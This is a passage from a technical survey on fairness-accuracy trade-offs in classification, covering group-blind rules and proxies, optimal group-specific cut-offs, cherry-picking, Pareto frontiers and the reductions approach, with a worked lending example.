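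Their main theorem compares rules with the same selection rate in each group. With access to the group, the most accurate rule accepts the people with the highest success probabilities in each group. A group-blind rule with the same two rates either makes identical decisions or swaps some of these people for others with lower probabilities, so it cannot be more accurate. The advantage of seeing the group can be larger than this comparison shows, because the decision maker can also choose different rates. The lender is an extreme case, because knowing the group adds nothing if everyone gets a loan. The whole difference of 12.5 points at parity comes from being able to accept 50 per cent of each group instead.

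When other features fully reveal the group, a flexible enough group-blind method can reproduce any rule that takes the group as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that the reproduced rule should be no less legally suspect than the original. They add that practitioners would have an incentive to collect features that predict the group but not the outcome.

When the features only partly reveal a person's group, some people lose out because they resemble the other group. Lipton and colleagues showed this by simulating 2,000 job candidates. Past hiring depended only on work experience. Women had 5 years of experience on average and men had 11. Women also had longer hair. Zafar and colleagues' method nearly equalised the hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old practice would have hired, and it hired several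 long-haired men whom the old practice would have rejected.

A second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women were admitted at almost equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added discrimination by changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Even so, the fairness constraint mostly changed rejections to admissions for applicants who looked female on those features, and admissions to rejections for those who looked male. Of the 43 applicants who lost their place, five were women.

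Lipton and colleagues then used five public datasets to compare the method with separate cut-offs for each group. The table shows the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, with accuracy in brackets. The separate cut-offs have the same accuracy as the group-blind method.

| Dataset | No constraint | Group-blind method | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% (0.85) | 29% (0.85) | 53% |
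| Bank marketing | 82% (0.89) | 102% (0.89) | 100% |
| Credit default | 88% (0.82) | 85% (0.74) | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% (0.87) | 69% (0.86) | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% (0.80) | 84% (0.79) | 100% |

The missing attribute does not explain all of these differences. On the credit data, the unconstrained classifier was both more accurate and fairer than the group-blind method, although it did not use the attribute either. A better group-blind classifier therefore existed in the same class, and the surrogate, the optimisation or the data must have kept training from finding it. In the admissions experiment, separate cut-offs raised the ratio only from 77.6 to 78.3 per cent at equal accuracy. Their main advantage was that they could raise it to about 100 per cent with a loss of less than one further point of accuracy, while the group-blind method could not go above 77.6 per cent.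 The experiments are more convincing as evidence of harm within groups than as a measure of what is lost by not using the attribute.

Later work supports the argument about proxies. Lohaus and Kleindessner (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that the more strongly they pushed a deep network towards equal selection rates, the more accurately they could recover race or gender from its internal state. They could also approximate the fair network's decisions by combining an ordinary prediction with an explicit prediction of the protected attribute. According to *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024), earlier research had proved that group-blind fair classifiers implicitly rely on estimates of the protected attribute. The general form of the best group-blind rule contains such an estimate.

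Whether blindness makes every decision maker worse off depends on the inputs and the fairness score. Liang and colleagues prove that it does when the inputs are "group-balanced", which roughly means that the best rule for each group makes fewer errors in that group than in the other.

### Linear models and deterministic rules

A model's form can prevent it from using features that reveal the group. Suppose the lender sees two yes-or-no features instead of the district. In group 1 the two features always match, in group 0 they always differ, and within each group both possible combinations are equally common. Together the features identify the group perfectly, and a small decision tree could use them to refuse group 1's middle band and accept group 0's.

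A linear classifier cannot represent the parity rule. Its scores for yes–no and no–yes add up to the same total as its scores for yes–yes and no–no. If it accepts both kinds of applicant from group 0, it must also accept at least one of the other two kinds, and therefore at least half of group 1's middle band. More data would not change this.

Allowing only deterministic rules can reduce accuracy just as much. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two equally large groups. Everyone in the first group has a success probability of 0.75. Half of the second group has 0.5 and the other half has 0, and the features do not separate people any further. A deterministic rule can equalise the selection rates only by accepting everyone or nobody, and either way it is wrong half the time. A lottery that accepts a random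 half of the first group and the better half of the second has an error rate of 0.375.

Agarwal and Deshpande prove that, within each group, the best rule for equal selection rates needs a lottery for at most one set of people with the same success probability. Banning lotteries therefore matters most when these sets are large, as with the lender's three bands. They also acknowledge that lotteries have a practical drawback, since the same person could apply twice and get different answers.

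### Why training misses the best members

A surrogate can lead training to the wrong rule even with unlimited data. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, study objectives of the form

prediction loss − λ · group loss,

where the group loss measures how badly the score predicts a person's group. Training thus rewards scores that reveal little about the group. They ask when minimising this gives the same decisions as minimising the corresponding objective with real errors and selection rates. For selection rates, the answer depends only on the slopes of the two losses at a score of zero, where the decision changes. The difference in slope between positive and negative cases has to be the same in both losses, and the slopes have to balance at the right cut-off.

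Violating the first requirement matters little for tracing a frontier. If the slope difference is k times as large in the group loss as in the prediction loss, training with λ produces the rule that is optimal for kλ, which is also on the frontier. Violating the second requirement moves the cut-off for everyone and can produce dominated rules.

Although Zafar and colleagues' covariance can fail badly, Song and colleagues verify that combining it with logistic loss meets the requirements. Their proof assumes that the model class contains every function of the features, but a linear class often lacks the function that minimises the surrogate. The proof also requires λ to be small enough for the objective to have a minimum. With these two losses, the permitted range of λ shrinks as success probabilities approach 0 or 1, because pushing a person's score towards infinity in these cases barely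 increases the prediction loss and can keep improving the fairness term. A model that memorises its training data treats every probability as 0 or 1. This fits the finding by Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg that the covariance had the least effect on complex models.

S-shaped surrogates have a different weakness. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) bounds the true gap for these surrogates when nearly everyone's score is on the flat part of the curve. A steeper curve puts more scores there, but it also shrinks the gradients and makes training harder.

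Imperfect optimisation is hard to distinguish from the other causes. Wilms and Heitz compared PF-SMG on Adult with cut-offs on the probabilities from an ordinary logistic regression. At the most accurate end of the frontier, the best cut-off is the same for both groups, so knowing the group does not improve accuracy, but PF-SMG was still less accurate. They attribute this to "structural or algorithmic limitations" without saying which. Both methods fit linear models without the protected attribute, which suggests that the optimisation is the cause.

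With finite data, training cannot reliably reach a chosen point on the frontier, even if the optimisation is perfect. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, bound the worst-case shortfall along the whole frontier for a single model that serves several groups. Sampling error affects the groups unequally, so they also derive how a designer should divide a limited sample among the groups.

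### The frontier of a fixed network

Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, ask how good a trade-off any fairness method can achieve with a given network architecture, such as ResNet-50, a standard image network. They call this the model-specific frontier. It is a kind of class frontier, but they measure it on a test set and count only classifiers that training on the available data can reach.

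Searching through all the network's weights is impossible, so they describe each classifier by four numbers, its true positive and true negative rates in each of the two groups. They then estimate the frontier in three steps.

1. Train the network several times without any fairness term, and record its accuracy overall and in each group.
2. Train it on each group alone as well, and keep the higher of the two accuracies for that group.
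3. For each fairness limit, find the four rates that give the highest overall accuracy without exceeding the accuracies from the first two steps.

The last step is to solve a small convex problem, which is fast. The solution is meant as an upper bound because it may combine rates that no classifier can achieve together.

An earlier frontier, in *FACT* (2020), shows what random changes to one trained classifier's predictions could achieve. Chai and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption, also moving the cut-offs gives a better trade-off, and several methods in their experiments went beyond the *FACT* frontier. Taufiq and colleagues add that there is no guarantee that any model in the class can reach that frontier. It is therefore not reliable as an upper or lower bound.

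On Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, the new bound was almost flat for equalised odds, measured here as the sum of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates. Chai and colleagues conclude that accuracy and equalised odds do not inherently conflict. But a flat upper bound cannot establish this, as the lender example shows.

Suppose the model class contains every rule on band and group. The highest accuracies are 0.725 in group 1 and 0.700 in group 0. A true positive rate of 0.8 and a true negative rate of 0.6 in both groups would match these accuracies, so the bound at perfect equalised odds is 0.7125, which implies no loss of accuracy. But no rule achieves those rates, because with a true negative rate of 0.6, the highest possible true positive rate is 0.76 in group 1 and 0.74 in group 0. The best rule that satisfies equalised odds accepts all of the top band in group 1 and the top two bands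 in group 0, plus four in eleven of group 1's middle band and one in eleven of group 0's bottom band. Its accuracy is 0.6875, so equalised odds lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues raised the same objection to *FACT*'s other, model-independent frontier. If the features carried no information about outcome or group, every classifier would accept people at the same rate whatever their group and outcome, yet that frontier would still allow perfect prediction. The accuracy limits that Chai and colleagues add tighten the bound but do not solve the problem.

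For the selection-rate gap, Chai and colleagues report a bound that falls noticeably as the fairness limit tightens. Their published formulas do not explain this drop on COMPAS. A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by as much as its error rate. COMPAS base rates are about 13 points apart, and the network is wrong about a third of the time, so the formulas allow equal selection rates with no loss of accuracy. The published curve may reflect a restriction that the formulas leave out.

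The bound could also be too low in places. It assumes that ordinary training finds the highest possible accuracy, but Liu and Vicente found a classifier that was more accurate for both groups than the one trained on everyone.

The experiments give firmer evidence about what people can do with a network that is already trained. Chai and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained its last layer with a separate constant for each group, which works much like separate cut-offs. Averaged over three runs, the results for equalised odds were:

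| Dataset | Original accuracy | Original score | Retrained accuracy | Retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6% | 38.9 | 63.9% | 1.0 |
| Adult | 85.2% | 20.7 | 83.5% | 3.1 |
| CelebA | 82.7% | 26.4 | 81.5% | 3.0 |

Most of the disparity disappeared while accuracy fell by less than two points, so the frozen layers already contained nearly everything a fairer classifier needed. The *FACT* method of random changes was less accurate and less fair on all three datasets. But the retrained layer takes each person's group as an input, which the original network may not do. The improvement therefore comes partly from a larger model class, and a decision maker who is not allowed to use the group could not adopt the retrained layer.

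## What do the best classifiers look like when every rule is allowed?

Finding the best linear classifier or neural network is hard because one set of parameters decides every case. If any rule is allowed, each decision can be made separately, and the best rule compares a person's success probability p with a cut-off that depends on their group. For the common fairness scores, the best rule accepts people above the cut-off, but for some others it accepts those below it.

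### Cut-offs for equal selection rates

Suppose group 1 has the higher selection rate, and define the signed gap as

G = P(D = 1 | A = 1) − P(D = 1 | A = 0).

The aim is to minimise error + λG, where λ is again the price of one unit of unfairness. Take one person in group a with success probability p. Leaving out a division by the size of the population, accepting this person instead of refusing has two effects:

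- The expected error changes by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.
- The signed gap changes by (2a − 1)/π_a, where π_a is group a's share of the population. This is positive in group 1 and negative in group 0, and larger for a small group, because one acceptance moves a small group's rate further.

The best rule accepts everyone for whom 1 − 2p + λ(2a − 1)/π_a is negative and refuses everyone for whom it is positive. A value of zero is a tie. Solving for p gives the condition for acceptance,

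p ≥ 1/2 + (2a − 1)λ / (2π_a).

The cut-off rises above one half in group 1 and falls below one half in group 0. No rule with an equal or smaller signed gap can have a lower error, because its sum would then be lower too. This rule is therefore on the full frontier, as long as λ is not so large that G becomes negative.

For the lender with three score bands, each group is half the population, so λ = 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.6 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. In group 0, the top and middle bands are above the cut-off and the bottom band is below it. In group 1, the middle band is exactly at the cut-off, so the lender can accept any share of it. Varying that share gives the rules on the line accuracy = 0.6875 + 0.1 × gap. For λ between 0.1 and 0.2, the formula gives the parity rule. Above 0.2, group 0's cut-off drops below 0.3, the rule accepts all of group 0, and the gap changes direction.

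The same steps work for other utilities. If an acceptance is worth 1.5p − 0.5 to the lender, the cut-off becomes 1/3 + (2a − 1)λ/(1.5π_a). Group 0's bottom band then gets loans once λ passes 0.025, but group 1's middle band would not lose them until λ reaches 0.2, so the best parity rule for this utility gives extra loans to group 0.

Hardt et al. and Corbett-Davies et al. had already shown that group-specific cut-offs are optimal when the gap must be zero. *The cost of fairness in classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2017) extended the result to partial fairness by adding a penalty for unfairness. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derived the size of the penalty for a given limit on the gap. One of its corollaries omits the 2 from the denominator of the selection-rate cut-off, but its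 general formula gives the version above.

### Equal opportunity and other linear scores

For equal opportunity, an acceptance matters only if the person turns out to have the good outcome, which happens with probability p. Let π_a1 be the share of the whole population that is in group a and has Y = 1. Accepting someone then changes the gap in true positive rates by (2a − 1)p/π_a1, and the same calculation gives

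p ≥ π_a1 / (2π_a1 − (2a − 1)λ).

False positive rates work the same way, with 1 − p in place of p and π_a0, the share in group a with Y = 0:

p ≥ (π_a0 + (2a − 1)λ) / (2π_a0 + (2a − 1)λ).

Both formulas assume that λ is small enough to keep the numerators and denominators positive.

In the lender's population, π_11 = 0.3125 and π_01 = 0.25. For equal opportunity, group 1's cut-off reaches 0.6 when λ is about 0.104, and group 0's is then about 0.41. Group 1's middle band again ties, and accepting a quarter of it gives equal opportunity, as before. Closing the gap of 0.18 this way lowers accuracy by 0.01875, or 0.104 per unit of gap, which equals λ.

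Zeng and colleagues treat all these cases together. They call a fairness score linear if it is the population average of d(x, a) · w(x, a), where d is the probability of acceptance and w is a weight that does not depend on the rule. The task is then to maximise one average while limiting another, the problem that the Neyman–Pearson lemma solves for statistical tests. The most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms rejects a hypothesis wherever the evidence exceeds a fixed multiple of the risk of a false alarm. Similarly, the best fair classifier accepts wherever the gain in accuracy exceeds a fixed multiple of w. If w is a linear function of p within each group, as it is for the three scores above, this condition becomes a cut-off on p.

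They also prove that raising λ from zero never increases the signed gap or lowers the error. To meet a limit ε, one therefore needs the smallest λ that brings the gap down to ε, which a one-dimensional search finds.

### General benefits and upper-bound thresholds

Wilms and Heitz drop the assumption that every acceptance is equally good for the person accepted. They give decision i a benefit v_ij for a person with outcome j, so accepting someone instead of refusing changes that person's expected benefit by

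b(p) = p(v₁₁ − v₀₁) + (1 − p)(v₁₀ − v₀₀).

The corresponding gain for the decision maker is f(p) = p(u₁₁ − u₀₁) + (1 − p)(u₁₀ − u₀₀). The only assumption is that the decision maker would accept everyone with Y = 1 and refuse everyone with Y = 0 if the outcomes were known. The fairness score can be any function of the groups' average benefits, such as the difference between them or the average of the worse-off group, which a follower of John Rawls would want to maximise. The averages can also cover only people with a certain outcome or decision, which allows for true positive rates and predictive values.

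Their theorem states that every Pareto-optimal rule uses a threshold on p in each group, either a lower bound (accept people above it) or an upper bound (accept people below it). The proof takes a rule that does not have this form in some group and improves it by an exchange:

1. Choose two sets of people in that group, with success probabilities p_j < p_k and population shares w_j and w_k.
2. Change their chances of acceptance by small amounts Δ_j and Δ_k that leave the group's average benefit the same, so that w_j · b(p_j) · Δ_j + w_k · b(p_k) · Δ_k = 0.
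3. The decision maker's utility then changes by w_k · b(p_k) · Δ_k · [f(p_k)/b(p_k) − f(p_j)/b(p_j)].
4. Choose the sign of Δ_k that makes this positive. Going through all the cases, Wilms and Heitz show that some pair of sets always leaves room for such a change unless the group already has a threshold rule.

The exchange does not change the group's average benefit, so the fairness score stays the same while utility rises. The original rule was therefore not Pareto-optimal.

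For selection rates, b(p) is always 1, and the exchange moves acceptances from people with lower p to people with higher p, which gives a lower-bound threshold. More generally, when the averages cover the whole group, upper-bound thresholds can be optimal only if b(p) changes sign at some p between 0 and 1, meaning that a positive decision is good for some people and bad for others.

Suppose, for example, a loan has a value of 1 to a borrower who repays and −1 to a borrower who defaults. The expected benefit to a borrower who repays with probability p is then b(p) = 2p − 1. The lender's stakes are the same as in the earlier example.

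| Band | Lender's gain from accepting | Applicant's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.2 |
| Bottom | −0.05 | −0.4 |

Without a fairness aim, the lender accepts the top two bands in both groups. The average benefit is 0.35 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0. Group 0's average cannot rise, because the lender already accepts everyone there who can expect to benefit and rejects everyone else. The gap of 0.15 can therefore close only if group 1's average falls.

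Lending to group 1's bottom band lowers it with the least loss of utility to the lender, 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 for each unit of benefit removed, and brings the gap down to 0.05. The rest of the gap can be closed by refusing people in the top band, which loses 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 per unit, or in the middle band, which loses 0.4/0.2 = 2. The best parity rule therefore lends to everyone in group 1's middle and bottom bands and refuses one sixth of its top band. The lender's utility per applicant falls from 0.3625 to 0.327. If only lower-bound thresholds were allowed, parity would mean lending to two thirds of group 1's top band and nobody else in that group, and utility would fall to 0.254.

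Wilms and Heitz found the same pattern in a smoother population with two groups of equal size. In group 0, p follows a Beta(4.5, 5.5) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.45. In group 1, it follows Beta(5, 3), with a mean of 0.625. For selection rates, every rule on the frontier uses lower-bound thresholds. For benefits of 1 and −1, both groups have lower-bound thresholds when the gap is above 0.18, but the best rule for group 1 has an upper bound when the gap is smaller.

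At the switch, the rule accepts all of group 1 and everyone in group 0 with p of at least 0.42. This is because lending to the weakest members of group 1 costs at most 0.5 per unit of benefit removed. Once they all have loans, the lender has to refuse someone, and refusing someone certain to repay costs 1 per unit, compared with 2 for someone with p = 0.6.

### The objection to cherry-picking

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, object to rules of this kind. They say a rule cherry-picks if it can accept one person while refusing another from the same group who is more likely to succeed. They distinguish this from treating two groups differently, which may compensate for an existing disadvantage. Cherry-picking can reinforce prejudice. If a company hires the weaker of two young applicants to meet an age target, colleagues who think young people are lazy will feel they were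 right.

The main example is a university whose admissions model has a higher precision for women than for men, where precision is the share of admitted students who complete their studies. The university could equalise precision by lowering the cut-off for women, but many of the additional students would complete their studies, so it would have to admit a lot of them. It could instead admit a few women who are almost certain to drop out, which would require very little extra teaching.

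Favier and Calders prove that for a wide range of fairness scores, optimisation alone can force a model to cherry-pick, even though the choice looks malicious. For example, a lower-bound threshold always gives a group a predictive value (precision) at least as high as its base rate, the share of the group with Y = 1. If the other group's predictive value is fixed below that base rate, the first group can match it only with a rule that passes over better candidates. Baumann had already shown that upper-bound thresholds can be optimal for this score. Favier and Calders confirm that separate lower-bound thresholds are enough for selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates.

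They conclude that treating fairness purely as an optimisation problem is disingenuous and potentially dangerous. The lender example supports part of this. A lender could rule out upper-bound thresholds and accept the lower utility, but the remaining parity rule would refuse most of group 1 without helping anyone in group 0. The problem is that the fairness score improves as much when the better-off group is harmed as when the worse-off group is helped. If the score were the average benefit of the worse-off group, the lender's original rule would already be the best for both utility and fairness. A different score can therefore remove the problem here without giving up optimisation.

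### Drawing the frontier from two distributions

The theorem narrows the search but does not say which thresholds are Pareto-optimal. Wilms and Heitz find them with a grid:

1. For each group, list M thresholds between 0 and 1, each once as a lower bound and once as an upper bound.
2. Calculate the decision maker's average utility and the group's average benefit for each of these 2M rules.
3. Combine every rule for group 0 with every rule for group 1, which gives 2M × 2M decision rules for the population.
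4. Delete the dominated combinations.

With M = 1,000, as in the paper's example, there are four million combinations, but each takes only simple arithmetic. The grid also works for nonlinear scores, such as the gap in predictive values, for which searching over a single trade-off weight is not enough.

The calculation requires the distribution of p in each group, but not the value of p for any particular person. Wilms and Heitz argue that estimating two one-dimensional distributions is much easier than learning to predict outcomes from many features. It is harder than it sounds, because the outcomes alone reveal only the mean of each distribution, which is the base rate. The shape usually has to be estimated from the scores of a prediction model, and if those scores are too extreme, the estimated frontier will be too optimistic. Applying one of the rules still requires a good estimate of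 p for each person.

### Lotteries and several scores at once

Wilms and Heitz describe the Pareto-optimal rules as deterministic, which requires p to vary smoothly within each group. Their proof divides the range of p into narrow bins and allows a fractional decision in the bin that contains the threshold. As the bins shrink, the fractional decision affects fewer and fewer people. If many people share exactly the same p, as in the lender's bands, it can still affect many people however narrow the bins are, and the best rule then needs a lottery.

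Favier and Calders point out that tabular data often have this property, since finitely many questions with finitely many answers give only finitely many values of p. They prove that the alternative to a lottery is to treat people with the same p differently based on some other feature. The lender could, for instance, accept applicants from group 1's middle band if they were born in the first half of the year. One version of Zeng and colleagues' result covers such populations, using carefully chosen lotteries.

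The theorem also assumes a single fairness score, so it does not cover equalised odds. The exchange argument fails there because it adjusts only two acceptance probabilities, and holding both the true and the false positive rate fixed leaves no freedom to change them.

Hardt and colleagues studied this case with ROC curves, which plot a group's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the cut-off moves. A rule that accepts everyone in a group who scores above a cut-off puts that group on its curve. If the two groups' curves meet only at their ends, where a rule accepts everyone or nobody, any other rule with equalised odds must put at least one group below its curve. For that group, the rule either uses a lottery or rejects some people who score higher than others it accepts. Zeng and colleagues give a formula for equalised odds with one cut-off per group, but it cannot cover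 such curves when the fairness limit is tight, because its rules would have to accept nearly everyone or nearly nobody, even where a lottery would be more accurate.

Handling more than two groups is easier. For equal selection rates, Zeng and colleagues give group *a* the cut-off 1/2 + t_a/(2π_a), where the adjustments t_a sum to zero across groups. When several protected attributes matter at once, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the best rules still correct the usual cut-off, but by an amount that can differ from person to person.

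Wilms and Heitz list one more restriction, that everyone in a group must have the same table of benefits. Their theorem also assumes that the decision maker can choose each group's rule independently, which usually requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

### When the rule cannot use the group

Let r(x) be the share of people with features x who are in group 1. Accepting people with features x changes the signed gap in selection rates by r(x)/π₁ − (1 − r(x))/π₀ per person, which simplifies to (r(x) − π₁)/(π₁π₀). The best group-blind rule therefore accepts when

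p(x) ≥ 1/2 + λ(r(x) − π₁) / (2π₁π₀).

Menon and Williamson derived a rule of this form, and Zeng and colleagues derived the version for a given limit. The cut-off is now higher for people whose features are more common in group 1 and lower for people who resemble group 0. When the features fully determine the group, r(x) is 0 or 1 and the formula gives the same two cut-offs as before.

For the lender who sees only the band, r is two thirds in the top band, one half in the middle and one third in the bottom. The bottom band reaches its cut-off at λ = 0.6, six times the λ at which the lender who sees the group can start closing the gap. This value is also the slope of the group-blind frontier, accuracy = 0.5625 + 0.6 × gap.

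For equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p(x) instead of adding to the cut-off. It also depends on a different estimate, the share of group 1 among people with features x who have the good outcome.

Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2023), in *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification*, describe the same solution more intuitively. They start with the most accurate rule and give each decision a bias score, which is how much reversing the decision would reduce the gap, divided by how much accuracy it would lose. The best fair rule reverses the decisions with the highest scores first and stops when the gap meets the limit. Reversing a decision loses little accuracy when p is close to one half, so borderline cases tend to change first.

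For example, suppose 80 per cent of group 1 lives in the northern half of the city and 80 per cent of group 0 lives in the southern half.

| Applicants | p | Share in group 1 | Most accurate decision | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, top | 0.8 | 89% | accept | 2.6 |
| North, middle | 0.6 | 80% | accept | 6.0 |
| North, bottom | 0.3 | 67% | refuse | −1.7 |
| South, top | 0.8 | 33% | accept | −1.1 |
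| South, middle | 0.6 | 20% | accept | −6.0 |
| South, bottom | 0.3 | 11% | refuse | 3.9 |

A negative score means a reversal would widen the gap. The northern middle band and the southern bottom band have the highest scores. The lender changed decisions in these same two bands earlier to reach parity, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 points.

That parity rule cherry-picks by Favier and Calders's definition, because within group 0 it rejects northerners from the middle band but accepts some southerners from the bottom band. A lender that can see the group never needs to cherry-pick to equalize selection rates.

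Equalised odds needs two bias scores, one for each rate, and the best rule reverses a decision when a weighted sum of the two is large enough. Chen and colleagues extend this to any number of gaps, so a rule can equalise selection rates by gender and by race at the same time.

### The shape of the full frontier

At each point on the frontier, λ is also the slope, so reducing the gap by a further small amount lowers accuracy by λ times that amount. Menon and Williamson, and also Zeng and colleagues, prove that for scores that are linear in the rule, the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the limit on the gap. Each further reduction of the same size therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before it. Menon and Williamson note that their proof does not cover the ratio of selection rates. Predictive values are not linear in the rule, so the proofs do not cover them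 either.

When p varies smoothly, the first reductions are almost free because they affect only people with p close to one half. Let g₀ and g₁ be the densities of p at one half in two groups of equal size. A small λ reduces the gap by about (g₀ + g₁)λ. Since the slope is λ, the total loss of accuracy is about

(reduction in the gap)² / (2(g₀ + g₁)).

In Wilms and Heitz's two Beta-distributed groups, the densities at one half are about 2.3 and 1.6. The most accurate rule has a selection-rate gap of roughly 0.40. Reducing the gap by 0.05 would lower accuracy by about 0.03 percentage points, and reducing it by 0.10 would lower accuracy by about 0.13 points. When many people share the same p, the frontier is made up of straight segments. The lender's frontier has only one segment because decisions change in only one band.

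In Menon and Williamson's analysis, the utility given up for fairness depends on how closely the outcome and the group follow the same features. In one of their examples, the only feature, x, is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outcome is positive whenever x is above 0, and a person is in group 1 whenever x is above a threshold t. If t is 0, the outcome and the group coincide. As t rises, they match less well, and fairness requires giving up less utility. The trade-off is a straight line for every t because each reversed decision turns a certain success into a certain error. When Menon and Williamson made the probability of a positive outcome rise gradually with x instead of jumping at 0, the frontier became curved.

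Tang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier*, report that accuracy can instead fall suddenly when a classifier aims for too much fairness. Their score is the average of the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, and their example has a single feature that follows a normal distribution in each group:

| Group | Mean if Y = 1 | Mean if Y = 0 |
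|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | −1 |

The frontier is steep in places but has no jump when each group has its own classifier, whereas accuracy drops by more than 0.2 at one point on the frontier when a single classifier is used for both groups.

The drop comes from restricting the classifier to a single cut-off on the feature. With standard deviations of 2, a cut-off of 4.5 gives an average gap of 0.22 and an accuracy of 91 per cent. Moving the cut-off slightly in either direction makes the gap larger. Getting the gap below 0.22 requires moving the cut-off to about −1.2, where the classifier accepts nearly everyone and has an accuracy of only 69 per cent.

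Accepting some people at random removes the jump. Suppose the decision maker accepts a random share s of people regardless of the feature and applies the cut-off of 4.5 to the rest. Accepting everyone leaves no gap, so the average gap becomes (1 − s) × 0.22. As s rises, accuracy falls gradually from 91 per cent towards 62.5 per cent, the accuracy of accepting everyone. The same method works from any starting rule, whether the gap is in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates. The full frontier therefore has no sudden drops under these scores, and they arise only when the model class is restricted.

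## What do training methods prove, and why do they not describe their solutions?

The formulas for the full frontier assume that p is known and that any rule is allowed. A training method has only a sample of people and a limited model class, so the proofs for such methods establish less. Some only show that no small change to the parameters would help. Others show that a classifier is the best in its class, either for a surrogate or for the real error and gap.

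### Points that no small step improves

The theory behind PF-SMG, the algorithm that improves a list of classifiers, is about Pareto stationarity. No small step can improve a stationary classifier on both objectives, but a useless classifier can also be stationary.

Suppose the lender's neural network has one hidden layer and all its weights are zero except for a constant in the output. The network then gives everyone the same score. If that score matches the overall repayment rate of 56.25 per cent, the gradients of the prediction loss and of the squared covariance are both zero, so the network is stationary. It accepts everyone and has no gap, but its accuracy is 0.5625, while the parity rule achieves 0.6875, also with no gap. Training normally starts from random weights and is unlikely to end at this network, but a proof that training reaches a stationary point does not rule it out.

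The theory is stronger for convex objectives, but not as strong as the convergence rates suggest. For strongly convex objectives, Liu and Vicente's main theorem bounds the difference between two weighted sums of the objectives. The first is the lowest value reached during the run, calculated with the weights of that step, and the second is the value at a comparison point, calculated with an average of the weights from all steps. Because the weights differ, the difference can be negative, as Liu and Vicente acknowledge, and a small bound does not prove that the classifier is close to optimal. To prove convergence to a particular Pareto-optimal classifier, they assume that the weights converge and that the weights during the run already approximate the final ones well enough. Nobody can check this in advance, because the final weights are known only at the end.

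### The best classifier for a surrogate

A linear classifier trained on logistic loss plus λ times the squared covariance has a convex objective, so training can find the global minimum. No other linear classifier has a lower objective value, even one with very different parameters, which stationarity alone would not guarantee.

But the guarantee applies only to the surrogates, not to the real error and gap. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives conditions under which the solution of a convex problem is close, in both error and fairness, to that of the intended problem. Without such conditions, zero covariance can leave a large gap, as it did in the example with two groups of four people.

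### The reductions approach

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) turns a fairness limit into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some people's errors count more than others'. It proves a bound on the real error and selection rates.

The result is a randomised classifier Q, which makes each decision by drawing one classifier from a list with fixed probabilities and applying it. Under the limit for equal selection rates, each group's rate may differ from the overall rate by at most c. With two equally large groups, each group's difference from the overall rate is half the selection-rate gap between them.

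The method treats training as a game between two players over the quantity

L(Q, λ) = error(Q) + Σ λ_k · (violation_k(Q) − c_k),

where k runs over the fairness constraints. The learner chooses Q to make L small. The opponent chooses the prices λ_k, which cannot be negative or add up to more than a budget B, to make L large. If Q breaks a limit, the opponent's best reply is to spend the whole budget on the worst violation. If Q meets every limit, the best reply is to set all prices to zero. With a large enough budget, the learner therefore does best with the most accurate mixture that meets the limits.

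The algorithm approximates the solution of this game in rounds:

1. Start with equal prices.
2. Find the single classifier that makes L smallest at the current prices.
3. Raise the prices of the constraints that this classifier violates relative to the others, and keep the total within the budget.
4. Average all the classifiers found so far into a mixture, and do the same with the prices. Stop if neither player could improve its position by more than a tolerance ν. Otherwise, return to step 2.

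Step 2 is a cost-sensitive classification problem. For the lender, the prices add a charge δ to each acceptance in group 1 and subtract δ from each acceptance in group 0. For δ between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to keeping everyone's true outcome as the label and changing the weights:

| Applicant | Correct decision | Weight of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | accept | 1 − δ |
| Group 1, would default | refuse | 1 + δ |
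| Group 0, would repay | accept | 1 + δ |
| Group 0, would default | refuse | 1 − δ |

At δ = 0.2, accepting someone from group 1's middle band has the same expected cost (0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48) as refusing them (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). The learner accepts the middle band when δ is lower and refuses it when δ is higher. δ hovers around 0.2, and the mixture of the two resulting classifiers is the lottery on the lender's frontier.

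The learner doesn't have to be designed for fairness, since the weights contain all the relevant information. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that the version in the Fairlearn software library works with any learner that has the standard fit and predict functions.

#### The bound

Let Q* be the most accurate mixture of classifiers in the model class that meets the limits in the population. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the returned mixture satisfies

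- error ≤ error(Q*) + 2ν + a sampling term
- violation_k ≤ c_k + (1 + 2ν)/B + a sampling term.

For most common model classes, the sampling terms shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of people. In the limit on selection rates, the size of the smallest group matters most.

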